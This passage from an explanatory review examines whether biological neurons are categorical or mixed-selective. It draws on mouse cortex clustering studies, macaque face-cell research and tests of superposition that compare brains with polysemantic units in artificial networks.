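where a is the average distance to neurons in its own cluster and b the distance to the nearest neighbours outside it. If a is 1 and b is 3, the score is 0.67. A score near zero means that the neuron is about as close to another cluster as to its own.

The score also depends on the shape of the cloud. A long, thin cloud with no gap can get a fairly high score when k-means cuts it in half. To allow for this, Posani and colleagues generated artificial populations from a single Gaussian cloud, with the same number of neurons, average weights and correlations between weights as the real population. They counted a region as categorical only if its score was significantly higher than those of the artificial populations. Hirokawa and colleagues had used a similar comparison to find categories in their rat study, so the two studies don't disagree just because they used unrelated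 tests.

### Clusters in primary sensory areas

Three regions passed the comparison with artificial populations: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the forelimb part of the primary touch area. In the prefrontal area that Posani and colleagues show for comparison, k-means produced groups that looked convincing when plotted, but the groups it produced in the artificial populations were equally good.

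Three regions are few to generalize from, and most of the primary touch area did not pass. The gradual trend across regions is stronger evidence. Posani and colleagues ordered the regions from sensory to cognitive, using a hierarchy that other researchers had derived from the anatomical connections between regions. Clustering decreased along this hierarchy, with a correlation of −0.63.

The linear model can't capture nonlinear mixing, so Posani and colleagues repeated the test on the neurons' average firing rates in each of 16 combinations of conditions. These averages include any nonlinear effects. The trend was almost the same, with a correlation of −0.62.

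The test is less likely to detect clusters in a region with few sampled neurons. To see whether larger samples would reveal clusters, Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from the non-categorical regions within each of four larger divisions of the cortex. Clusters appeared in two divisions, the somatomotor and the medial, and also when they pooled neurons from the whole cortex. These clusters probably reflect differences between regions, since each region has its own typical mixture of weights. The prefrontal neurons still formed a continuous cloud when pooled, so small samples are unlikely to be the only reason that no clusters appeared there.

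Even the primary sensory areas did not have one type of neuron per variable, and their clusters were not well separated. In the primary visual area, some clusters depended mainly on the block, others on whisker movement, and one on a combination of side, contrast and choice. To find out which variables mattered most in each area, Posani and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much the silhouette score fell. Reward and whisker movement mattered most in the auditory area, and wheel movement and choice mattered most in the forelimb area.

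The clustering test doesn't measure what proportion of neurons are mixed. A continuous cloud could consist mostly of neurons dominated by a single variable, as long as no gap separated them from the rest. The test therefore can't establish the claim in the title of the Zuckerman Institute's press release, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. The weights are so diverse that many neurons probably respond to several variables, but counting them would require testing each neuron separately, as in the regression described in the first section.

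### Clusters and dimensionality

Neurons that respond alike add few dimensions to a population's activity, so we would expect categorical regions to have lower dimensionality. To measure it, Posani and colleagues used the 16 combinations of stimulus side, contrast, block and amount of whisker movement, with two values for each variable. They calculated the average activity in each condition and asked how evenly the differences between conditions were spread over the directions of activation space. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

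PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one direction has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio is 1.7, although the activity still varies along four directions.

The participation ratio rose along the hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.75, and was lower in regions with better clusters (−0.75). Posani and colleagues explain the second relation mathematically. If every neuron in a cluster responded identically, the cluster would act as one large neuron, and k clusters could produce at most k dimensions. For looser clusters with randomly placed centres, they derive an upper limit on the participation ratio:

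PRₘₐₓ = M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

Here M is the number of conditions and σ measures how much the neurons within a cluster differ, relative to the spread of the cluster centres. With 16 conditions and four clusters of identical neurons, the limit is about 3.0. If neurons within a cluster differ as much as the centres do (σ = 1), the limit rises to 7.8. So four clusters can support low or fairly high dimensionality, depending on how much the neurons within each cluster differ.

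The formula predicted the measured ratios well, with a slope of 1.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But clustering and dimensionality describe the same table of firing rates, one by comparing its rows and the other by comparing its columns. They are bound to be related somehow, so the correlation can't show that the cortex lacks clusters because this adds dimensions.

### How many groupings can a readout separate?

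A region may also have a low participation ratio because it doesn't distinguish all 16 conditions. For each region, Posani and colleagues merged any conditions that a linear decoder couldn't distinguish using that region's activity. This left 5 to 16 distinct conditions per region, and the number increased along the hierarchy.

They then divided the remaining conditions into two groups in 200 random ways and trained a linear decoder on each division. They measured shattering dimensionality as the fraction of divisions on which the decoder reached at least 65% accuracy, whereas Bernardi and colleagues had averaged the accuracy. The fraction was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, including the primary sensory areas.

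Merging conditions didn't guarantee this result. If four conditions produce points along a line in activation space, a decoder can distinguish any two of them, but a single threshold can separate only one of the three possible divisions into pairs.

The 65% criterion makes the test fairly easy, though. A threshold can't separate two of the divisions of these four points, but it can still classify three of the four points correctly (75%) in each. Similarly, if neurons responded only additively to four binary variables, the decoder couldn't always tell whether an odd number of the variables were 1, but without noise it could still classify 11 of the 16 conditions correctly (69%). Real activity is noisy, which makes such partial solutions less accurate, so the results may well depend on nonlinear mixing, although the near-maximal fraction alone doesn't prove it.

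Apparent mixing could also come from the mouse's choice and its reward, which were not among the four variables that defined the conditions but depend on combinations of them. For example, a mouse is more likely to make a mistake when a faint stimulus appears on the side that is rare in the current block. A neuron that responds only to reward could therefore seem to combine side, contrast and block.

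The change of title may reflect the difference between the two measures. The participation ratio was low in primary sensory areas, so the preprint's phrase "always high-dimensional" fits only the other measure, the fraction of separable divisions. In a talk abstract, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) describes separability as maximal after accounting for the information that each area encodes. This qualification matters because a region with five distinct conditions can score nearly the same as one with sixteen while representing much less about the task.

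### What the mouse results mean for vision

The results for the primary visual area do not show that its neurons form types according to the visual features they detect. The task had only two visual variables, side and contrast, and the clusters depended partly on the block and on whisker movement. Each neuron in this area also responds to only a small part of the visual field, so the neurons might form different groups simply because the stimulus fell within that part for some and outside it for others.

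The decline in clustering along the hierarchy is also poor evidence about later visual areas, because most of them were not tested. In the division of the cortex that Posani and colleagues call visual, only the primary area had enough neurons for the test. They also tested two areas with visual functions that they place in the medial division, and neither was categorical.

The mice had to centre a stimulus, which didn't require them to recognise anything. The experiment can show that neurons in many regions combine information about what the mouse sees, expects and does. It can't show whether a neuron responds to two unrelated objects, as the cat-and-car unit does, because it never varied the object. A neuron that responds to only one kind of object would still count as mixed here if its response also changed when the mouse moved.

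Posani and colleagues think the main limitation of their study is that the task was simple. Their mice had practised one task extensively, and work on recurrent network models suggests that only complex tasks require clusters. Recording during several difficult tasks might therefore reveal types of neuron that this task could not.

Monkeys have shown the opposite trend in dimensionality. Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, recorded from six cortical areas in monkeys that had learned to sort visual stimuli into categories. Towards the prefrontal cortex, neural activity reflected these categories more strongly and its dimensionality fell. The categories were groups of stimuli, not clusters of neurons, so the result doesn't contradict the absence of neuron types in mice. But it suggests that rising dimensionality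 is not a general property of cortex. Sorting rewards an animal for ignoring differences within a category, which could lower dimensionality in later areas, although the species and measurements were also different than in the mouse work.

Khosla and colleagues (2024) found preferred response patterns that recurred across individuals in large parts of the visual and auditory cortex of humans and monkeys. They did not find the same structure in a preliminary analysis within regions that respond mainly to one category of object. However, the human data came from functional MRI, which averages over many neurons and could hide types of neurons that single-cell recordings would reveal.

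## Do neurons in higher visual cortex respond to unrelated objects?

When monkeys are shown hundreds or thousands of different pictures in studies of object vision, most of their visual neurons respond strongly to some that seem unrelated by everyday standards. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, give the example of a neuron that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

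That sounds like the cat-and-car unit, but the three pictures may share a visual feature. For instance, they could all show a long body with a row of supports underneath. A neuron that detected such rows would respond to a single feature, although one without a name. If the pictures share no such property, the neuron is the biological counterpart of a polysemantic unit. The neuron might also respond to all three objects because the animal has often encountered them together.

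Most of the evidence comes from three stages of the object-recognition pathway in macaques: V1, the primary visual cortex; V4, an intermediate area with neurons that respond most strongly to particular curves, textures and colours; and inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage. IT contains several face patches, small regions where many neurons, called face cells, respond more to faces than to other objects.

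### The axis code

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, proposed a simple rule for how face cells respond to different faces. They described each face by 50 numbers. Half of the numbers give its shape, meaning the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and the other half give its appearance, meaning the texture that remains once shape is removed. The response of a cell is then

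r = c·f + c₀

where f is the list of features, c is a list of weights and c₀ is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of faces, called the cell's preferred axis. The response depends only on how far along this axis a face lies.

Two faces can therefore look very different and still evoke the same response if they differ only at right angles to the axis. Chang and Tsao created such faces and found that single cells responded to them identically. Many face cells with different axes can together specify any face, although no single cell of this kind identifies a particular person. According to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, activity from 205 neurons was enough to reconstruct the faces a monkey had seen.

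In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of neurons encode faces, and they call the alternative, one neuron per face, a straw man.

Bao and colleagues (2020) extended the axis idea from faces to objects in general, using a space derived from AlexNet, an early image classifier. Researchers build such a space by running many pictures through the network and finding the directions along which the activations of a late layer vary most. The first two directions in the object space run roughly from round to spiky and from animal-like to inanimate. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that these two directions form a map across IT, with the face patches in one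 quadrant.

On this account, a face cell responds to a clock because the clock lies partway along the same axis as faces. The table shows an invented cell whose response is 0.8 times an object's roundness plus 0.6 times its resemblance to an animal.

| Object | Roundness | Resemblance to an animal | Response above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| clock | 2 | −1 | 1.0 |
| lizard | −0.25 | 2 | 1.0 |
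| chair | −1 | −1.5 | −1.7 |

The cell responds most to the face and equally to the clock and the lizard. But the clock excites it by being round and the lizard by looking like an animal, so the two share no property that excites the cell. A cell with a single axis can therefore respond to more than one feature. The cat-and-car unit also has a single axis, since it computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. Besides showing that a neuron's responses fit an axis, researchers have to find out what the objects that excite it have in common.

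### What else excites a face cell?

Face cells are useful for studying this question because they are known to respond mainly to faces. According to *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, they also respond somewhat to clocks, fruits and single eyes. To find out why, the researchers used XDream, an algorithm that shows a monkey images from a generative network, keeps those that make a neuron fire most, and varies and combines them to make new ones. People then rated how much the resulting images looked like faces.

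The images evolved for face cells looked only slightly more like faces than those evolved for other neurons. Face cells responded more to ordinary photographs that people rated as more face-like, but they also responded strongly to the evolved images, which had low ratings. The cells therefore seem to respond to something that faces usually contain but that can occur without a face.

In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) narrowed this down using pictures of everyday objects in which people see faces. Face cells responded to these pictures, but the strength of their responses didn't track people's ratings of how face-like the pictures looked, and the parts didn't have to be arranged like a face. The responses depended mostly on the parts that people see as eyes, which are just pieces of an object when seen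 alone. Clocks, fruits and eyes are all compact and rounded, so a local feature like this could plausibly explain the odd mixture.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, studied how face cells respond to objects that aren't faces. They analysed responses to 1,379 images at 449 recording sites in and around face patches. Non-face objects evoked graded responses, and the pattern of these responses predicted how strongly a site preferred faces. The pattern also contained information about the site's tuning that the site's responses to faces did not.

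This is evidence against an arbitrary pairing. If a network had put cats and cars on the same unit by chance, we could predict little about the unit's response to cars from its responses to animals. If responses to objects predict responses to faces, the two probably have a common source.

It is less clear what that source is. In the recordings of Vinken and colleagues, information from deep networks trained to recognise objects in general explained the relation, while colour and simple shape properties, such as roundness, did not. That supports a common axis in object space, but such an axis combines many network features and may have no short description. The networks also contain polysemantic units, so those features aren't guaranteed to be simple.

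Experience may also contribute. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that face-selective neurons also respond to other objects located where a face ought to be, such as above a body. A hat in that position could excite a face cell without resembling a face. The hat and the face are related because they occur in the same place, but someone who saw only a list of the pictures that excite the cell might conclude that it responds to unrelated things.

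### Shape or meaning?

Outside the face patches, a cell's main trigger is seldom obvious, so some researchers have instead compared how whole populations of cells respond to different objects. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys 213 greyscale pictures of objects and recorded 94 neurons in anterior IT. They calculated the correlation between the population responses to each pair of objects, then asked whether objects that evoked similar responses were similar in meaning, shape or simple properties such as brightness.

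A program divided the objects into two groups according to the responses, and the groups differed in the area of their objects. Objects with a large area made up more than 60% of one group and about 20% of the other. All the pictures had the same overall diameter, so a large area meant a bulky object and a small area a thin one. Animals and other living creatures made up about 40% of each group. Faces ended up among other round things, including a cup, a ball, a brain and a sea urchin.

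Meaning mattered for only a few groups, such as birds and four-limbed animals, which evoked more similar responses than their shapes could explain. For most objects, shape or simpler visual properties explained why the responses were similar. This fits the axis account, and the gradient from bulky to thin objects resembles the round-to-spiky direction in object space.

However, the two main directions of the population's activity, including the one related to area, accounted for only about 15% of its variation, so most of the differences between the neurons' responses to different objects have some other basis. We also can't infer what excites a particular cell from similarity across a population. A group of round objects can evoke similar activity overall even if some cells in the population also respond to a guitar.

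Individual IT neurons can be selective for texture as well as shape. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports the responses of 28 neurons in one monkey to 80 silhouettes and 480 natural textures. Neurons that responded to only a few of the silhouettes tended also to respond to only a few of the textures (r = 0.68). The correlation compares only how selective the neurons were, so it can't show whether a neuron's preferred shapes and textures have anything in common.

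### Neurons that match a single factor

A different approach is to look for neurons that respond to only one thing. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared face cells with the units of a β-VAE. This is a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from the list. Training reduces the total

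reconstruction error + β × penalty

The penalty grows as the numbers depart from independent random noise, so storing information in them increases it. A large β therefore limits how much information the network stores in the list, and each number tends to represent one factor that varies independently of the others. For faces, these factors include age and gender. The network learns them without labels.

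Higgins and colleagues found a strong correspondence between the factors in the β-VAE and the tuning of single neurons, stronger than for the other models they tried. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, a later study of the human brain, describes several of these neurons as close one-to-one matches with single units of the β-VAE.

If the axes of face cells pointed in arbitrary directions, we would expect most cells to mix age, gender and other factors. One-to-one matches suggest that at least some neurons line up with factors people can name. This result is more specific than the original axis code, which allows a cell to have any combination of weights.

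The agreement is not complete, though. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that neurons in these patches mainly encode specific parts of the face and head, whereas age and gender affect the whole face. A neuron that seems to encode gender could instead respond to a local detail that differs between men and women, such as the eyebrows. Higgins and colleagues compared the model with responses to faces, so a neuron that matched age perfectly could still respond to clocks. Researchers have since reanalysed these recordings, and those of Vinken and colleagues, to look for superposition.

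### A code that changes within one response

Shi, Bi and colleagues found that a neuron's preference can change while the monkey is looking at a picture, whereas all of these studies treat it as fixed. They recorded from two face patches while monkeys viewed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. For every cell, they fitted one axis to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces, both in a 60-dimensional space derived from AlexNet. If a cell used the same axis for faces and objects, the two fitted axes should agree.

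Averaged over the whole response, the neurons did not respond to unrelated objects. In the main sample of 151 cells, the object axes mostly pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie, so objects excited the cells more if they were more like faces. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions. A cell's face axis predicted none of the variation in its responses to objects, and its object axis predicted none of the variation in its responses to faces. When the researchers applied the same analysis to AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction, the two axes agreed.

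The disagreement depended on time. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the face axis pointed the same way as the object axis. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed direction along the main dimensions of object space in 62% of the cells, while the object axis kept its direction. The reversal took less than 20 milliseconds. At the same time, the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces, and with enough cells, a decoder could tell individual faces apart better from the later activity than from the earlier activity.

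Shi, Bi and colleagues interpret the early phase as detecting that a face is present and the later phase as identifying whose face it is. Bodies without faces excited the cells more than some faces did but never triggered the switch between phases, so a strong response isn't enough to cause it. The researchers suspect that connections within the face patch produce the switch.

These cells have nonlinear mixed selectivity by the definition in the first section, because the effect of a visual property on their firing depends on whether the picture shows a face. But this doesn't make them polysemantic, because in the early phase they respond to objects that resemble faces, and in the later phase they become tuned to more features of faces.

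But the switch makes lists of effective pictures harder to interpret, because an average firing rate combines two codes. Two pictures could produce the same average, one through a strong early response and the other through a long late one. The units of a network like InceptionV1 produce one set of activations per image, so their mixtures can't arise this way. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) makes the related point that artificial networks with stable tuning may not fully model primate vision.

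### Evolving two images for the same neuron

Wang and Ponce tested more directly whether superposition could explain why IT neurons respond to such different pictures. They generated images with two networks. BigGAN makes realistic pictures of whole objects, while DeePSim makes patterns that look more like textures. While they recorded from a site in a monkey's brain, two evolutionary algorithms, one for each network, kept proposing new images near those that had evoked the most activity at that site. If the site responds to one feature, both networks should end up producing it, each in its own style, but if it responds to several unrelated features, the networks might end up producing different ones.

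In posterior IT, the searches succeeded about equally often, in 67 of 106 sessions with DeePSim and 65 with BigGAN. When both succeeded, the final images from the two networks evoked almost the same average activity. The images looked different overall but often shared a detail. At one site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a patchwork of colours with an orange-red spot in the same place. At another site, one image showed a bird-like creature and the other showed a brown curved surface that resembled the curve of the bird's neck.

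To check this across sites, Wang and Ponce estimated which part of each image best explained the activity. These maps had a median correlation of 0.13 for two images from the same site and 0.004 for images from different sites. They also compared the images using the features of an artificial network. Pairs from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for mismatched pairs. They conclude that local features shared by many objects explain the results better than superposition does, though they allow that superposition may still occur at certain moments in the response.

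The examples are persuasive, but the averages are weak evidence. The similarity scores vary so much that, if they are roughly normally distributed, a pair from the same site would be more alike than a mismatched pair only about 56% of the time. The maps also show only where the important region is, so a neuron that responds only to the lower left of the picture would produce matching maps even if its triggers there were unrelated.

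A more serious problem is that Wang and Ponce found the same pattern in artificial networks, where two images evolved for the same unit were more alike than images evolved for different units. Some of those units are polysemantic, so the average similarity can be positive in a population where many members respond to one feature and others respond to several.

Their recordings also qualify the axis account. If a response is a projection onto an axis, it should keep rising as an image moves further along that axis. Wang and Ponce took the images that had evolved with BigGAN, changed them step by step in various directions, and measured the activity. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected firing gave a curve with a peak, and only 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After unsuccessful searches, steady changes were more common than peaks. An axis may therefore describe a neuron's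 responses well only for images far from the one that excites it most.

### Excited by one feature, suppressed by another

Pictures can also lower a neuron's activity, since many neurons fire at a moderate rate even when little is on the screen. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied both excitation and suppression in V1 and V4. They trained artificial networks, which physiologists call digital twins, to predict how individual macaque neurons respond to natural images. They then used these models to search 1.2 million photographs for the ones predicted to excite or suppress each neuron most.

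The study focused on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images. A model of each neuron ranked photographs by predicted response. The top ten tended to resemble one another, and so did the bottom ten. A neuron in V4 might respond strongly to one kind of curved contour and be suppressed by a particular texture or combination of colours. The two features were usually not opposites. Images that excited one neuron often suppressed others, and the same pattern appeared in mouse visual cortex.

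A neuron of this kind responds to two apparently unrelated features, but with opposite signs. This resembles the toy model that represents one feature with the positive half of a dimension and another with the negative half. A neuron with a raised baseline could similarly represent one feature with firing rates above the baseline and the other with rates below it. Franke and Karantzas describe the coding as a continuum between two poles, which sounds like a single feature. But when they predicted the modelled activity of V4 neurons from how similar each photograph was to the most and least effective ones, they could account for only 23% of the variation on average.

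The similarity among the top ten photographs is also a less stringent test than it seems, because a polysemantic neuron could pass it. If a neuron responded to two unrelated objects, and each appeared in five of its top ten photographs, 20 of the 45 possible pairs would still match. The average similarity would then easily exceed that of random photographs.

Reviewers raised other doubts in eLife's public reviews. One noted that the models predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well enough to include, which could undermine the results for that area. The same reviewer questioned whether equalising the images by a simple measure of contrast had removed the effects of contrast, and whether the responses to the much larger set of photographs could be trusted without testing. The reviewer also questioned whether "dual-feature selectivity" was much of a conceptual advance, since earlier work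 had already shown suppression by particular images. It also remained unclear what the suppressive features were and how they arose.

In reply, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues weakened their claim about contrast. They attributed the poorer performance of their V4 models to the complexity of the area and to missing context, and argued that excluding badly predicted neurons protected their conclusions. The exclusion makes the remaining results more reliable, but it may have removed the neurons with the most complicated preferences, which could well include any V4 neurons that respond to unrelated objects. The other reviewer found the study convincing.

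### People and things that belong together

The human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala, has neurons that are selective in a more abstract way than those in the visual cortex. Some respond to many different pictures of one particular person (Cao, 2025). They appear to contribute to memories of events.

Some of these neurons respond to more than one person or thing. De Falco and colleagues (2016) found that the people and things that excite the same neuron tend to be associated with each other. A hypothetical neuron might respond to both a patient's sister and the town where she lives. The two have no visual property in common, so no axis in a space of shapes would link them, but they are still related because the sister lives in the town.

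Superposition favours sharing a cell between features that rarely occur together, whereas association favours sharing between people and things that often occur together, in life or in thought. Such pairs would be poor candidates if cells were shared mainly to save space. Their overlap makes more sense if it helps one memory bring up another.

The comparison is limited because it concerns memory, not image recognition. An experimenter can also easily miss an association that only the patient knows, or find one after the fact between almost any two famous people. The finding therefore depends on comparing the associations between pictures that excited the same neuron with those between pictures that did not.

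### Too few pictures, too many cells

Researchers cannot search for a neuron's triggers as thoroughly as they can for an artificial unit's. Wang and Ponce showed about four images per second while the monkey kept its gaze still. At that rate, showing the 1.2 million photographs in the digital-twin study would take 83 hours, even without breaks or repetitions. Baldassi and colleagues used 213 pictures. A set of that size might contain only one car and could easily miss a second trigger. It could also make a neuron look more mixed than it is, because if the neuron responds to one clock, one apple and one face, it is hard to tell what they share.

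Evolving images extends the search beyond a fixed set, but it can miss a second type of image that strongly activates the neuron, as optimisation can with artificial units. Digital twins allow a wider search, as long as the model accurately predicts the neuron's responses to untested images.

Recording errors can also make a neuron appear to respond to unrelated objects. An electrode often picks up spikes from several cells, and software has to use the shape of each spike to assign it to a cell. If two cells produce spikes of similar shape, the software may treat them as one cell. A cell that responds to faces and a neighbour that responds to cars would then look like a single neuron that responds to both. This error doesn't occur with artificial units, because each unit's activation can be read directly.

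Functional MRI mixes signals on a much larger scale. In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026) analysed the responses of four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. Even the places most selective for faces, bodies or scenes responded to several dimensions, some of them unrelated to the preferred category. But each measurement covered a cube 1.8 millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a cube could respond to several dimensions even if each neuron in it responded to only one.

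Some of the monkey studies deliberately include recordings that combine signals from several cells. Both posterior IT sites described above (the orange-red spot and the curved neck) were multi-units, meaning small groups of cells that the software had not separated. Pooling cells should make a shared feature harder to find, so it is unlikely to have produced the resemblance between the images at those sites. But it could explain why the resemblance was so faint across the whole sample, and the individual cells may have been more selective than the group.

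## Does visual cortex store features in superposition?

Visual cortex might store features in superposition, but the evidence so far can't show that it does. In the most direct test, Klindt and colleagues applied one method to an image network, recordings from monkeys' face patches and human brain scans. In all three, they found combinations of units, neurons or voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) whose preferred images resembled one another more than those of the individual elements did. They therefore suggest that the brain may use superposition.

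Superposition is a more specific claim than mixed selectivity because it requires more features than neurons. To show it in a brain area, researchers would have to count both.

### An index of interpretability

Klindt and colleagues score a direction u in activation space by taking the five images that activate it most and comparing them with one another:

II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over all pairs of the five images

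They call this score the interpretability index. Their main measure of similarity, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in the layers of a trained image network. The index can detect some polysemantic units that would do well in the matching task from the human experiments. If three of a unit's five strongest images show cats and two show cars, only four of the ten pairs match, which lowers the index. But if all five show cats, the index is high even if cars also activate the unit.

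Klindt and colleagues tested whether LPIPS agrees with people by using it to simulate the participants in the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues. They measured its agreement with people's choices by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet50 and was lower in later ones. This moderate agreement supports the similarity measure but not the index itself.

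Because of this result, they studied an early layer of 256 units in a ResNet50 trained on small photographs from ten categories. They used k-means to sort the photographs into clusters with similar activations. The centre of a cluster is an average activation pattern across the 256 units, so it defines a direction.

The cluster directions had a higher index than the single units, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. Their average index was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for directions from a sparse autoencoder (values closer to zero mean that the images are more alike). The simulated participants also predicted the clusters' preferred images more accurately, including images that activated the clusters only moderately. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by average colour and smallest when it compared them by category.

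Most sums of two units had a lower index than the better of the two, but a good fraction had a higher one. Units that already had a high index gained least, as we would expect if each already represented one feature.

### Face patches and brain scans

Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to face-patch recordings from Vinken and colleagues. Some clusters responded most to faces, and others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. The advantage of clusters over single sites was at least as large as in the ResNet50. Vinken and colleagues had concluded that face cells take part in a general code for objects. Klindt and colleagues add that this code may consist of interpretable features in superposition.

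Klindt and colleagues' second dataset, the responses of 159 neurons to 2,100 human and monkey faces, was a harder test because Higgins and colleagues had used it to argue that single face cells line up with factors such as age. The clusters were again more interpretable than the neurons. They also tended to match the units of 400 β-VAEs, the networks that Higgins and colleagues had used to find these factors, better than the neurons did. Klindt and colleagues conclude that single neurons may sometimes line up with a factor, but that groups of neurons do so more closely.

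The brain scans came from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. In the one person whose brain areas were analysed separately, clusters were more interpretable than voxels in every area. The gain was larger in early visual areas when images were compared by colour, and larger in areas that respond most to faces and bodies when images were compared by category. The clusters also carried over better than single voxels between people and between sessions.

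### Why interpretable directions are not enough

A cluster can have a higher index than a neuron even if every neuron is monosemantic. Suppose eight neurons each respond to one of eight independent properties, such as being round or red, and each property occurs in half of the pictures. The pictures that activate the roundness neuron most strongly are all round, but any two of them agree on only half of the other seven properties on average, which makes 4.5 of the eight, or 56%. Eight clusters could sort the same pictures by three properties, so that one cluster contained everything round, red and furry. Two pictures from that cluster would agree on an average of 5.5 of the eight properties, or 69%. The cluster scores higher because its pictures share three properties instead of one, even though this population has no more features than neurons.

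The number of clusters isn't evidence of superposition either. Finding 128 or 256 directions can't show that a layer of 256 units represents more features than it has units. Finding 512 could, but k-means divides the images into 512 clusters whatever the layer represents. It also assigns each image to only one cluster, whereas a layer in superposition has to represent several features of the same image so that a later stage can read each of them.

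When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained network, clusters were already more interpretable than units. Training shifted what the clusters reflected from simple properties such as colour towards object category. But an untrained network has random weights and no learned features to fit into limited space, so the gap between clusters and units, which is the evidence for superposition, partly reflects the images and the method. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models.

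The brain recordings are also noisy, unlike the ResNet50's activations. Suppose ten neurons all respond to the age of a face, and half of the variance in each neuron's response is independent noise. Each neuron then has a correlation of 0.71 with age, but their average has a correlation of 0.95. A direction that pools many neurons can match a factor better than any single neuron just because it is less noisy. This could explain why the clusters matched the β-VAE units better and were more stable between scanning sessions.

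Clusters also had an advantage when Klindt and colleagues compared people. To transfer a cluster to another person's brain, the researchers averaged that person's responses to the images in the original cluster, so those images helped define the cluster's counterpart. A voxel, however, had to be paired with whichever voxel in the other brain responded most similarly.

The scans reveal little about single neurons. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that each voxel already combines the activity of multiple neurons, and call this an interesting extension of the superposition hypothesis. But the mixing that their method undoes may come from the scanner rather than from the neurons.

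Recording single neurons avoids this problem but creates another, because an experiment samples only a tiny share of an area's cells. If an area's 1,000 neurons represent 1,000 features along orthogonal directions, none aligned with a single neuron, the features are rotated relative to the neurons but not in superposition. A readout of the whole area could recover every feature without interference. But if an experimenter records only 100 of these neurons, their responses depend on all 1,000 features, so the recording meets the definition of superposition, with ten times as many features as neurons, even though the whole area does not.

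### Are the axes of single neurons special?

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test of whether single neurons matter more than arbitrary combinations of them. The test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of images. As De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, two systems, such as two brains or a brain and a network, respond to the same stimuli. The researchers pair each unit in one system with the unit in the other whose responses correlate with it most strongly. They then measure each pair's correlation on stimuli they didn't use for the matching.

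Next, they randomly rotate one system's activation space and repeat the matching. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotated ones should match the other system just as well.

For example, suppose two monkeys each have one neuron for roundness and one for redness, and the two properties vary independently and by the same amount. Each neuron then has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other monkey. If we rotate one monkey's activation space by 45 degrees, both of its new axes mix the two properties equally, and the best correlation falls to 0.71. If the neurons in both monkeys were already random mixtures, a random rotation would not change the best correlation on average.

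Khosla and colleagues applied their methods to several kinds of neural data and to networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The original axes also required fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage than rotated ones.

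The size of the effect also matters. De Varda and colleagues ran the test on language models and also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. With the original axes, the average correlation between models was 0.27, and a random rotation lowered it only to 0.25. The best rotation gave a much higher correlation than either. They report that the axes of perceptual cortex and of convolutional networks, as measured by Khosla and colleagues, come much closer to the best possible match.

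This is compatible with the finding that clusters are more interpretable than neurons. Khosla and colleagues compared single elements with random directions, while Klindt and colleagues compared them with directions chosen to group similar responses. Neurons could easily do better than random directions and worse than the chosen ones.

Special axes don't rule out superposition either. De Varda and colleagues stress that a special axis need not be monosemantic. If every monkey had a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, these neurons would match perfectly across monkeys. But the result does make it unlikely that each brain mixes its features in its own arbitrary way, because mixtures that arose by chance during development, like those in incidental polysemanticity, should differ from one animal to the next.

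It's less clear why axes would recur. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that systems that learn a hard task should end up alike because it has fewer good solutions than an easy one. According to de Varda and colleagues, the theory predicts that single units will agree if a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. This would be true of cortical neurons with their own thresholds.

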